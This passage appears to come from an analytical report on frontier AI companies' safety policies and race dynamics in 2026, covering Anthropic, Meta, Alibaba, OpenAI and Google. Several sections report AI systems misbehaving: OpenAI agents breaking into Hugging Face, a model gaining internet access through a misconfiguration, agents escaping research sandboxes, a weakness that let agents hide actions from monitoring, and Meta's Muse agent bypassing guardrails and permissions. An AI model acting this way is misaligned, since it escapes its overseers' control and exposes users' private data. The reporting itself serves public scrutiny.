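Anthropic still makes firm promises to keep protections at least as strong as the ASL-3 ones and not to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. It also promises to have outside experts review a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

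If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because other companies' models are dangerous too, it must explain the comparison and get approval from its board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who appoint some of the directors. If OpenAI lowers its safeguards because of a rival's model, it must publicly acknowledge doing so.

On automated research, however, Anthropic asks more of the industry than it promises to do itself. It recommends that any developer with a highly capable model protect it against the best-equipped attackers and show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research and a record of all critical AI development, but it does not guarantee that the company will meet this standard. thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that if the recommendations describe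 what safety requires, Anthropic would fall short of its own standard by doing less. He calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

Anthropic said it removed the pledge because the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

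The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can't settle whether Anthropic's argument is right, because all the teams in the model are equally careful. The argument holds only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would go on without it, by enough to outweigh the effect of having one more competitor. Anthropic may be right, but it is assessing its own carefulness.

Anthropic had already considered competition in 2023, when it explicitly refused to let rivals' dangerous models lower its standards because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. It gave up the pledge in 2026 before finding out the consequences of keeping it. It concedes that the situation it fears, in which a responsible developer pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen".

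thezvi thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He does give it credit for announcing the change before it had to act on it. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite inside Anthropic, thinks that making such specific commitments was the mistake and that ambitious goals work better. He was not at the company when it made them.

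The newsletter Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made the pledge and $380 billion when it dropped it, twelve days after closing a $30 billion funding round. The newsletter does not claim that the higher valuation or the funding led Anthropic to drop the pledge. A more valuable company has more to lose from a pause, but it can also afford to pause for longer.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8, the fifth version in under five months. Not every change loosened the policy; in April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers.

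### How a lead can require a delay

An appendix to version 3.0 describes how rivals affect Anthropic's decisions. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no one else will soon have one, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

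Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic can't yet match their precautions. If just one competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's commitment to delay does not cover the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. One careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment, just as one would be enough to lower the standard under OpenAI's competitor clause.

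Suppose Larkfield has adopted Anthropic's rule and needs 12 weeks to make a new model safe, and its nearest rival is eight weeks behind. If Larkfield considers a lead of four weeks or less insignificant, it waits four weeks and then goes ahead with a third of the safety work done. Under the 2023 policy, it would have waited all 12 weeks and fallen four weeks behind. Which policy is better depends on how careful the rival is. A careless rival would take the lead with a dangerous model under the older policy, but if the rival is about as careful as Larkfield, the new policy skips eight weeks of safety work for very little benefit.

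Anthropic does not specify how large a lead must be to count as significant. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Even a lead of several months may not trigger the rule, because Anthropic needs clear evidence about models that its rivals may be keeping secret.

### Claude Mythos Preview

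In February 2026, the month of the rewrite, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of partners, who used it to strengthen their defenses. In June, when Anthropic had better safeguards against cyberattacks, it made Mythos-class models generally available.

The thresholds in version 3.0 cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic had therefore not promised in its main safety policy to restrict Mythos, but did so anyway. The 2023 policy might have required the restriction, because a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse had to withstand expert attempts to misuse it, including for cyberattacks, before a general release. That policy also allowed early access for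 vetted users, so it could have led to almost the same result.

The restriction lasted about four months, compared with 13 days for Google's Argon. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Mythos Preview has no overall score on Epoch AI's index, so it is unclear whether it would have taken the lead from OpenAI's models.

Neither Amodei nor Anthropic has said how much revenue the company lost. To estimate it, we would have to take what customers would have paid for Mythos between February and June, subtract what they spent on older Claude models instead, and adjust for payments from the partners and for any customers who came to Anthropic later because of its caution. Investors do not seem to have been alarmed. On May 28, with Mythos still restricted, Anthropic announced that it was raising money at a valuation of $965 billion,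 two and a half times its February valuation. Investors may have valued it so highly partly because they knew how good Mythos was.

Outsiders can't rule out other reasons for the restriction, such as too few chips to serve a large model to everyone or fear of what the government would do after a major attack. Thezvi thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of the decisions Amodei is proud of, though he does not say whether Mythos was one of them. Amodei described the lost lead in October, while answering a critic. Still, the partners got access in order to defend their systems, and the general release followed once the safeguards had improved, which fits concern about misuse better than a shortage of chips.

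Anthropic had already removed the pledge when it held a model back for about four months. This suggests that its leaders' judgment matters at least as much as its written policy. That is reassuring for anyone who trusts their judgment, but it gives others no commitment to hold them to.

### The LessWrong critique

*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critique on the forum LessWrong, infers Anthropic's plan from its actions rather than its statements. On this reading, Anthropic will race to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause to do alignment research until its lead runs out. It would then let AI improve itself very rapidly and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive step that ends the danger from everyone else's AI.

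The middle of this plan is close to Anthropic's published policy, since the appendix commits the company to delay while it has a significant lead. Some evidence also supports the first part. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed compute deals worth $500 billion, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and had begun before his September call to slow the field down. The pivotal act is the least certain part because the policy doesn't mention one.

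CA23 grants Anthropic quite a lot:

- Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to achieve, and Anthropic has one of the few fully worked-out plans for it.
- The plan might be the best one available if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible.
- People today are not especially moral, which might justify Anthropic in gathering power.
- Anthropic's models are obviously better behaved in ordinary use than OpenAI's.
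- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
- Anthropic has probably led competitors to improve some safety practices that they would otherwise have left alone.

Despite all this, CA23 considers the strategy deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic will probably have a lead of less than a month when it needs one. An earlier forum post, *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, similarly argued that racing to automate AI research makes no sense unless Anthropic really expects to be ahead, because fear of falling behind would otherwise keep it from pausing.

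A month would be very little time, because Anthropic gives the outside reviewers of its risk reports 30 days to comment and the lead could be gone before they finished. The estimate is lower than Amodei's "few months" and the median of about seven weeks that Epoch AI found for individual models. Those two figures describe the past, while CA23 is predicting what will happen when AI is much more capable. A given gap in ability could take less time to close if AI speeds up research at every leading company, but it could grow if only the leader has such an AI.

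The Mythos decision fits CA23's account poorly. A company racing as fast as possible in order to pause at the end would save its lead for that pause, but in the spring of 2026 Anthropic gave up much of its lead to protect against cyberattacks. The day after CA23's post appeared, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Both decisions fit the Race to the Top better, unless Anthropic thought it could easily regain the lead.

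In his essay of that day, Amodei proposed a way around the problem of a short lead, though he was not replying to CA23. He wants a law limiting how fast any company may use AI to build more capable AI. If all the leading developers had to wait, Anthropic would not need to be ahead of them to have time for safety work.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic pulls its rivals toward better practices but says it also pulls them toward superintelligence. He considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate", so for him this is a bad trade. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is by Nate Soares, who had objected to Hassabis's plan for a standards body. He isn't sure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would do it worse. But he thinks anyone who does so has an even greater duty to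 try to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary, and that Anthropic's leaders don't act as if they believed their own warnings.

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended companies in Anthropic's position against calls to stop unilaterally. Thezvi summarizes his argument and disagrees with it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen. Without one, he thinks much of the remaining hope lies with companies that take the danger seriously, and that persuading them to stop would leave the work to companies that don't. Thezvi replies that people who may be building something that could kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

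## Meta and Alibaba: AGI as the goal of companies that earn their money elsewhere

OpenAI and Anthropic would have little to sell without frontier models. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, earns nearly all its money from advertising. Alibaba is China's biggest online retailer, and cloud and AI services brought in less than 25% of its revenue in the three months to September 2026, based on figures in The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*. Either company could give up on AGI and remain large, but their heavy spending on it isn't strong evidence that they want AGI for its own sake, because the same spending also improves advertisements and brings in customers who pay to use the data centers.

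### Meta's goal and what it paid for

In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an Instagram video that the company's long-term vision was to build general intelligence and open-source it responsibly. He wrote that July that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so the company gave up little revenue by publishing the weights, or parameters, of its Llama models for others to use.

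Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. City AM's *Inside the privacy risks of Meta's new AI app* mentions that Meta then committed $14 billion to a deal with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. That was a high price for a minority stake in a supplier. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to run a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Altman claimed that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. Altman was trying to keep his staff, so his figure may be unreliable.

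In July 2025, Zuckerberg began to call the goal "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that helps each person pursue their own aims. Meta had promised to give general intelligence away, but he now wrote that it would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The company has since decided model by model whether to release the weights. In April 2026, it withheld the weights of Muse Spark, which Axios called its first model under Wang. In August it released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights, according to Hindustan Times.

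Safety might explain Meta's change of policy, because a company can't take back model weights once it has published them. Money might also explain it, since Meta now hopes to earn billions of dollars from AI. Either motive would lead a company to publish its weaker models and keep the strongest private, so the change doesn't show which one mattered.

Meta made $72.2 billion in capital expenditures in 2025 and planned up to $145 billion for 2026, compared with as much as $205 billion at Google's parent company. On an earnings call in October 2025, Zuckerberg told investors that building computing capacity early would put Meta in the best position if superintelligence came soon, and that if it came later, Meta could use the extra compute for its existing business. That fallback may reassure shareholders, but it also makes the spending weak evidence that Meta is pursuing AGI.

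In February 2025, before the hiring began, Meta published a safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, which covers catastrophic misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons. If a model would uniquely enable such a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce the danger enough, Meta is supposed to stop developing it. If the model would only give substantial help, Meta can keep working on it but is not supposed to release it.

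The rule about stopping is stricter than Google's framework, which restricts release more than development. But if a rival's public model already offers the same help, Meta's model doesn't "uniquely" enable anything, which gives Meta some of the freedom that a competitor clause would.

### The Muse delay

Zuckerberg's example of Meta taking safety seriously was its decision to delay Muse over a different kind of danger. Muse, which launched on September 8, 2026, is an agent that can send emails, book travel and make payments for its user. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) wrongly describes the agent as one of Meta's models, which are also called Muse.

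NDTV's *Mata's New AI Agent Can Access Others Apps To Send Emails*, a Reuters report, calls Muse the centerpiece of Zuckerberg's plan for personal superintelligence. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said at the launch that Meta had put off the release in April to make Muse more secure. A week later, Zuckerberg wrote on X that Meta had delayed it "for several months to focus on safety and security".

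There is some reason to believe them. Shah gave his explanation a few days before Amodei called for a slowdown, so Zuckerberg didn't invent it to answer Amodei. Meta also had an obvious reason to worry, because an agent with access to someone's email and payments can do harm that a chatbot can't. And Meta probably lost something by waiting. Muse had more than 10 million downloads in its first ten weeks or so, and about a quarter of the people who set it up return each day, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. But Meta was still ahead of its competitors in November, so it doesn't seem to have lost the market because of the delay.

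Both men were describing the delay after it had ended. Shah also said that Muse had to meet minimum requirements for model performance as well as for safety, security and privacy, so an agent that didn't work well enough in April would also have been delayed. In the week of the launch, one employee complained that Muse stopped watching for tickets after about 15 minutes, and Bosworth kept getting logged out. The April version was presumably even less reliable, and that alone could explain much of the delay.

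Muse also had security flaws when Meta released it. Employees reported that it had uploaded sensitive information without permission and, in one case, got around its guardrails and exposed someone's private photos. By November, Reuters had reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions since the launch:

- An employee who had never discussed banking with Muse received two bank balances in the middle of a chat about fishing weather.
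- Another got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service that she had not knowingly connected.
- Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission.

Reuters then tested Muse's access to Signal with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society. On an Android phone and an Apple laptop, Muse bypassed Meta's tool for connecting apps and used permissions from its initial setup to read Signal messages. An iPhone blocked the same requests.

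Meta called these isolated incidents. It said that many of the apparent leaks were hallucinations, information Muse had made up, and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters couldn't establish whether the bank balances belonged to real people.

Shah may still be right about why Meta delayed Muse, because the extra months may have prevented worse problems. But Meta launched Muse while its own employees were still reporting serious flaws, so it was willing to accept some risk to get the product out. Shah's account would be much easier to believe if Meta published what it found in April and what it changed afterwards. It would also help to know whether the April version already met the performance requirement.

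### Zuckerberg's case against a common slowdown

Zuckerberg used the delay to argue that AI companies don't need to slow down together. In the post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces, he says each laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. He argues that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, and that a company whose model causes harm can face heavy liability. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote. This view differs from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which safety slows a team down.

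He is probably right about the failures that customers notice. Someone whose agent books the wrong flight may well stop using it. But Muse kept topping the download charts while Meta's employees complained about it in internal posts, which customers hadn't seen and so couldn't react to. Customers also have little reason to reject an agent that serves them well but harms someone else.

Liability is supposed to cover that gap, and Zuckerberg says it will keep Meta careful. But Meta is trying to reduce its liability through Muse's terms of service, which hold users responsible for what the agent does. A court might not accept those terms, particularly if the injured person never agreed to them.

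He also wrote that Meta had committed the "significant majority" of its compute to serving people rather than racing toward recursive self-improvement, and that other companies could do the same. Outsiders could check this promise if Meta published the split. The promise is fairly easy for Meta to keep, since it makes its money by serving people. It also leaves a lot of compute that could go toward recursive self-improvement. If a significant majority means 70%, and if all of the $145 billion went into compute, the other 30% would be worth about $44 billion, more than half of Meta's capital spending in 2025.

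Still, if Meta keeps the promise, that would be some evidence that it does not put AGI ahead of its products. Pichai, by contrast, says Google is giving up cloud revenue to keep chips for frontier research.

### Alibaba's "primary objective"

On February 20, 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that the company would spend more on cloud and AI infrastructure in the next three years than it had in the past ten. In his prepared remarks (Alibaba, 2025), he also promised more money for AI models and for AI in the company's shopping business, but he didn't mention AGI.

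Alicia Yap, an analyst at Citigroup, asked how all this would affect cloud margins and profits. Wu answered through an interpreter, "The pursuit of AGI is our primary objective," according to MarketBeat's *Alibaba Group Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

Wu then described AGI as AI that can do 80% of what humans can. Since wages make up about half of world GDP, he said, AGI could influence or even replace half of the world economy. This is a rough way to estimate a market, because 80% of what people can do doesn't necessarily account for 80% of their wages. A company that replaces its workers with AI also won't pay the AI supplier everything it used to pay them.

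Four days later, Alibaba set the amount at 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) or more over three years. The Alibaba filing with the Hong Kong stock exchange doesn't name AGI. The press release from the same day, also by Alibaba, does, but calls it the "primary long-term objective". The company's description of its aims has kept changing since:

| Date | Occasion | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| February 20, 2025 | Prepared remarks to investors | Technological leadership and growth in cloud |
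| February 20, 2025 | Answer to an analyst | AGI |
| February 24, 2025 | Stock exchange filing | AI-driven growth and a leading role in cloud |
| September 24, 2025 | Developer conference | Superintelligence |
| March 2026 | Merger of AI teams under Wu | To "create, deliver, and apply tokens" |
| September 22, 2026 | Developer conference | Intelligence as "a commodity supplied at scale" |
| November 19, 2026 | Quarterly results | Return on invested capital and positive cash flow |

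Zawya's *Alibaba positions for accelerated AI growth in second half of 2026* (2026) reports the mission for the merged teams. 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026) also remarks on the change between the two conferences. Alibaba is still pursuing superintelligence, however. In September 2026 it presented its future Qwen 5 model as part of that effort, according to JawaPos' *Alibaba Bangun Ekosistem AI dari Cip hingga Pusat Data untuk Kejar Superinteligensi* (2026). The grander goals appear mostly at developer conferences and the financial ones in shareholder documents, with Wu's answer to Yap as the exception.

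Wu also explained to investors why Alibaba could do well without building AGI first. Alex Yao of J.P. Morgan pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek was giving its models away. Wu replied that the differences between companies' models were narrowing, but that every model, open or closed, would need a cloud to run on. He compared AI to electricity and Alibaba's cloud to the power grid. A grid owner needs power stations but doesn't have to own the best one, so Alibaba could profit from an AGI that another company built.

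This may be why Alibaba has moved toward openness while Meta has become more selective. In August 2026, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first time it had done so for a model in its largest class, according to Mint's *Alibaba’s profit dives 75% after amping up AI spending, shares fell 3%*. Anyone can run the model outside Alibaba's cloud, but many users will need to rent cloud computing.

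### Superintelligence and the budget

Wu devoted his September 2025 speech to superintelligence. ChinaTalk (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology, called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea. In the English translation in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), Wu says that AGI now appears inevitable and that AI will then surpass people. In the last of his three stages of AI development, models improve their own training and design, and progress accelerates.

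Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all treat AI that automates AI research as a danger in their safety policies. Wu says Alibaba is optimistic about how people will coexist with superintelligence, but does not discuss how anyone would keep control of it. A year later, Alibaba (2026) announced that Qwen3.8-Max had spent more than a month improving itself in fully automated runs. After 33 cycles, its score on Artificial Analysis's index had risen from 40 to 45. Alibaba presented this as progress toward recursive self-improvement.

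Alibaba has accepted lower profits to invest in AI. Its profit fell by more than 75% in the quarter to June 2026, partly because of AI spending, and Wu said he would put growth in AI ahead of short-term profit. In the six months to September, capital spending was about 118 billion yuan, almost as much as the original plan implied for a whole year. Alibaba's shares fell by about 40% between the start of 2026 and November.

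The goal of AGI doesn't explain this spending particularly well. Wu announced the plan and the goal on the same call, so the order of events doesn't show whether the goal led to the plan. He also reported that 60% to 70% of new demand was for inference, the running of finished models. Any cloud company would build data centers to meet that demand. Wu's target for the larger budget was to raise cloud and AI revenue fivefold to $100 billion in five years.

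In September 2026, Alibaba announced that it would have more than 20 gigawatts of data center capacity by 2032. On the November 19 results call, Wu said the company might lower that target and its capital spending while keeping its $100 billion revenue target for cloud, according to HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會* (2026). This hints at his priorities, since a company that put AGI first might have kept the capacity target and accepted later revenue. But Wu may not have had that choice, because new American export rules were restricting Alibaba's access to chips and he expected the shortage in China to be at its worst in 2027 and 2028.

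### Safety in the explanation to shareholders

Zuckerberg and Wu gave investors similar assurances that the data centers would pay for themselves even if AGI came late or somebody else built it. Neither man brought safety into this argument. Alibaba's filing and press release on the 380 billion yuan don't mention AI safety either.

An earnings call is weak evidence about a company's safety work. The analysts had asked about margins, and a company can run a good safety program without telling them about it. Wu's omission of safety from his speech on superintelligence is stronger evidence, because he had chosen the subject and had plenty of time to discuss it.

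Zuckerberg gives a commercial reason to spend money on safety. He wrote that trust and alignment were "quickly becoming the most important capabilities" that would distinguish one company's agents from another's. A Meta shareholder who believes this should support a delay that makes Muse more trustworthy, but would not have this reason to support a delay over a danger that customers never notice in a product that is already selling well.

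## The training pauses and withheld releases of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. By the end of September, OpenAI had twice stopped training its most capable models and had shelved a model it planned to release. Anthropic also paused some training. Customers hardly notice a pause in training, but every day of it helps rivals, so the pauses are the strongest available test of whether companies can put safety ahead of being first.

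### What stopped, and for how long

OpenAI explained its summer pauses in an August 18 post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and gave later dates in *Path to Astra*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* covers the September pause. Anthropic described its summer pause in an August 31 post. In the table, RL stands for reinforcement learning.

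| Company and date | What stopped | What continued | How it ended | Releases around that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, two weeks after the July break-in | RL training of its latest models for release | Other research, work on products | OpenAI secured its research systems and extended its monitoring | |
| OpenAI, until August 28 | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | New security and safety rules for the run | Meta's Muse Glimmer in August |
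| OpenAI, from August 7 | Parts of the work on Astra | Astra training and tests that met stricter security rules | OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient on September 1 | GPT-6 Astra on September 3 |
| Anthropic, several weeks in summer | Outside cyber tests and riskier RL training | Less risky RL training | | Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 |
| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | Attempts by AI agents to break out of the research systems | OpenAI fixed the flaws they found and cut off internet access | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, Google's Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 |
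| OpenAI, reported September 28 | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | | OpenAI shelved the release | GPT-6.1 Sol followed |
| Anthropic, autumn | Training of its next model | | A delay of at least six weeks | |

OpenAI's first pause did not stop its work toward better models. Other research and work on customer products continued, Fortune (2026) reports. In mid-August, with the largest run still on hold, OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, according to a later article in Fortune (2026). Those experiments may not make up for the missing frontier run, and OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

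OpenAI restarted the largest run six days before it released Astra. According to OpenAI, that run was for future versions of Astra, so restarting it could not have helped finish the released version, though the timing makes it look as though OpenAI ended the pause in order to launch. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on the day it cleared Astra for release.

OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in on July 21, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. If its largest run would otherwise have gone ahead from that day, OpenAI lost 38 days on it. The September pause took another 11, for a total of 49 days, about as long as the median leading model stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index. OpenAI probably lost less than that, since it learned something from the smaller runs in the meantime, but a company with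 a close rival could lose its place in 49 days.

The delay to Astra itself is harder to measure. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a frontier developer promised to slow one of its own models because of cyber risks. But OpenAI had not announced a release date, and it said from the start that it would release Astra eventually, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The effect of Google's 13-day restriction on Argon is similarly hard to measure.

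GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case because OpenAI had planned a release month. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Reuters, that OpenAI shelved the October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra for staying within scope and used this to justify releasing it, so the newer model was less dependable in this respect. How much revenue OpenAI lost depends largely on how many of the customers who would have paid for GPT-6.1 Astra found the weaker GPT-6.1 Sol suitable.

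OpenAI's September pause was broader than the one in summer. It began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI's two main rivals carried on during the pause. Anthropic released a new model two days in, and Google announced Argon the day before it ended.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research systems. The agents found ways out, which OpenAI closed before it resumed training on October 1. The public learned of the restart on October 23. A day earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous AI behavior, had described further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the nonprofits it had fixed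 every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither had checked this.

### The employees' letter

In late July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement that 1,386 people eventually signed. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing that automation.

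The open letter from frontier lab employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi considers this essential to the letter's success. People could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or when to act. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

The signatories should know the subject well. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. But their claim about pressure also excuses them, because Amodei and Pachocki help decide how fast their companies go, and much of the pressure on each company comes from the other. An employee with no say over training runs has less reason to exaggerate the pressure. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

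As of July 28, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the letter, according to a count reproduced by thezvi. The percentages are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. Anthropic's higher share is consistent with it attracting more people who worry about AI, but signing is also less risky for employees whose chief executive has signed.

OpenAI unilaterally slowed some of its training that same summer, so a company can resist the pressure at least partly. But every training pause with a known end lasted weeks, and OpenAI's example doesn't show that a company could stop unilaterally for a year.

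### What the companies would do alone

OpenAI and Anthropic said in June that the world should be able to slow AI development. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes OpenAI's proposal for an international body that could coordinate a slowdown. Their leaders went further in September.

On September 6, three days after Astra's release, Pachocki called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind*. He expected that the current speed of progress could continue until AI improved itself, and he thought nobody was prepared for the consequences. He wrote that no laboratory understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". In a second post the same day, OpenAI reported that researchers now got 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist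 says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

Pachocki promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but OpenAI decides when that is needed. He also wanted broader measures, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place across companies. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he argued that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against rogue agents. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness, a warning that is needed because companies could cite defensive AI to justify almost any training run.

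According to people who heard him, Altman told staff that week that OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with several other labs, though some of them might refuse (The Business Times, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei called for international cooperation and asked AI companies to admit outside evaluators, who would track safety practices and report incidents. He said Anthropic would admit them whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed within hours and promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). But Umoh (2026) points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits on speed Amodei proposed depended on the whole industry.

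Both companies therefore agreed to let outsiders watch their work without waiting for other companies to do the same, but left most of the slowing down to a common agreement. This makes sense in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a team that adds safety precautions alone falls behind. Letting outsiders watch also demands less of the companies than slowing down. The exception is Pachocki's promise to withhold scaling, which he made two weeks before the September pause.

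Outside evaluators could make a race worse if they carried information between companies. In the race model, teams that can see one another's strength usually take more risks. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR's staff because they may also work for other companies, and METR's team at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR.

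### The delayed share sale

Altman also told Fortune on September 12 that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until 2027, and gave safety as the reason. OpenAI had filed confidential paperwork for the sale in June and had tentatively planned it for as early as the end of 2026.

Staying private could help a company pause. If a publicly traded company made an announcement like the one in September, its share price would fall within minutes, and managers who own shares would lose money too. But delaying a public share sale doesn't by itself slow down any training run.

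OpenAI had other reasons to wait. Sceptics quoted by Hindustan Times mention the rising cost of computing power and the competition for business customers. More than 15 American states had opened investigations into OpenAI over the break-in, and Senator Josh Hawley announced another investigation two days before Altman's interview. Few companies would choose to raise money from the public at such a time. OpenAI may have been sincere about safety, but these reasons explain the delay at least as well.

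### Washington and Google

The letter's signatories had asked the American government for help with slowing down. On September 8, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded to the general idea of a slowdown, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). The companies make the same argument about their competitors. If Bessent is right, that is a reason to negotiate with China, as many of the signatories wanted.

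President Trump said on September 13 that "negative forces" were behind the warnings and that the warnings were about things that wouldn't happen. On September 29, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. None of these steps slows the companies' AI development. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the steps as voluntary and says the accord signaled no regulation for now.

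Hassabis agreed with Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk on September 12 that AI development needed to slow, but he had handed the daily running of Google DeepMind to Kavukcuoglu five weeks earlier. Google announced Argon 18 days after Hassabis's statement, though it restricted access at first. In November, Kavukcuoglu said that Google's focus had always been on the frontier and that it had never once hesitated, according to Segye Ilbo. He may have had doubters of Google's AI work in mind rather than people who wanted a slowdown, but Google was not offering to slow down.

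Google's return to the top of the rankings does not seem to have made OpenAI or Anthropic abandon their caution. Morris reports record daily use of Google's Neon model and better morale among its researchers, but no change of plan at either rival. OpenAI wrote in November that its safety requirements were slowing its releases, and in December it asked for stricter common standards. A year earlier, it had responded to Gemini 3 by declaring a code red. But the public learned of the code red only through a leaked memo, so the absence of a similar announcement in 2026 is weak evidence that the companies' plans stayed the same.

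### Evaluators move in

Anthropic had let six METR employees into its offices by October 15, 33 days after Amodei's promise. They have company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks and incidents. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly disagree with them.

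Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, but evaluators in the lowest of its three tiers still need approval to publish.

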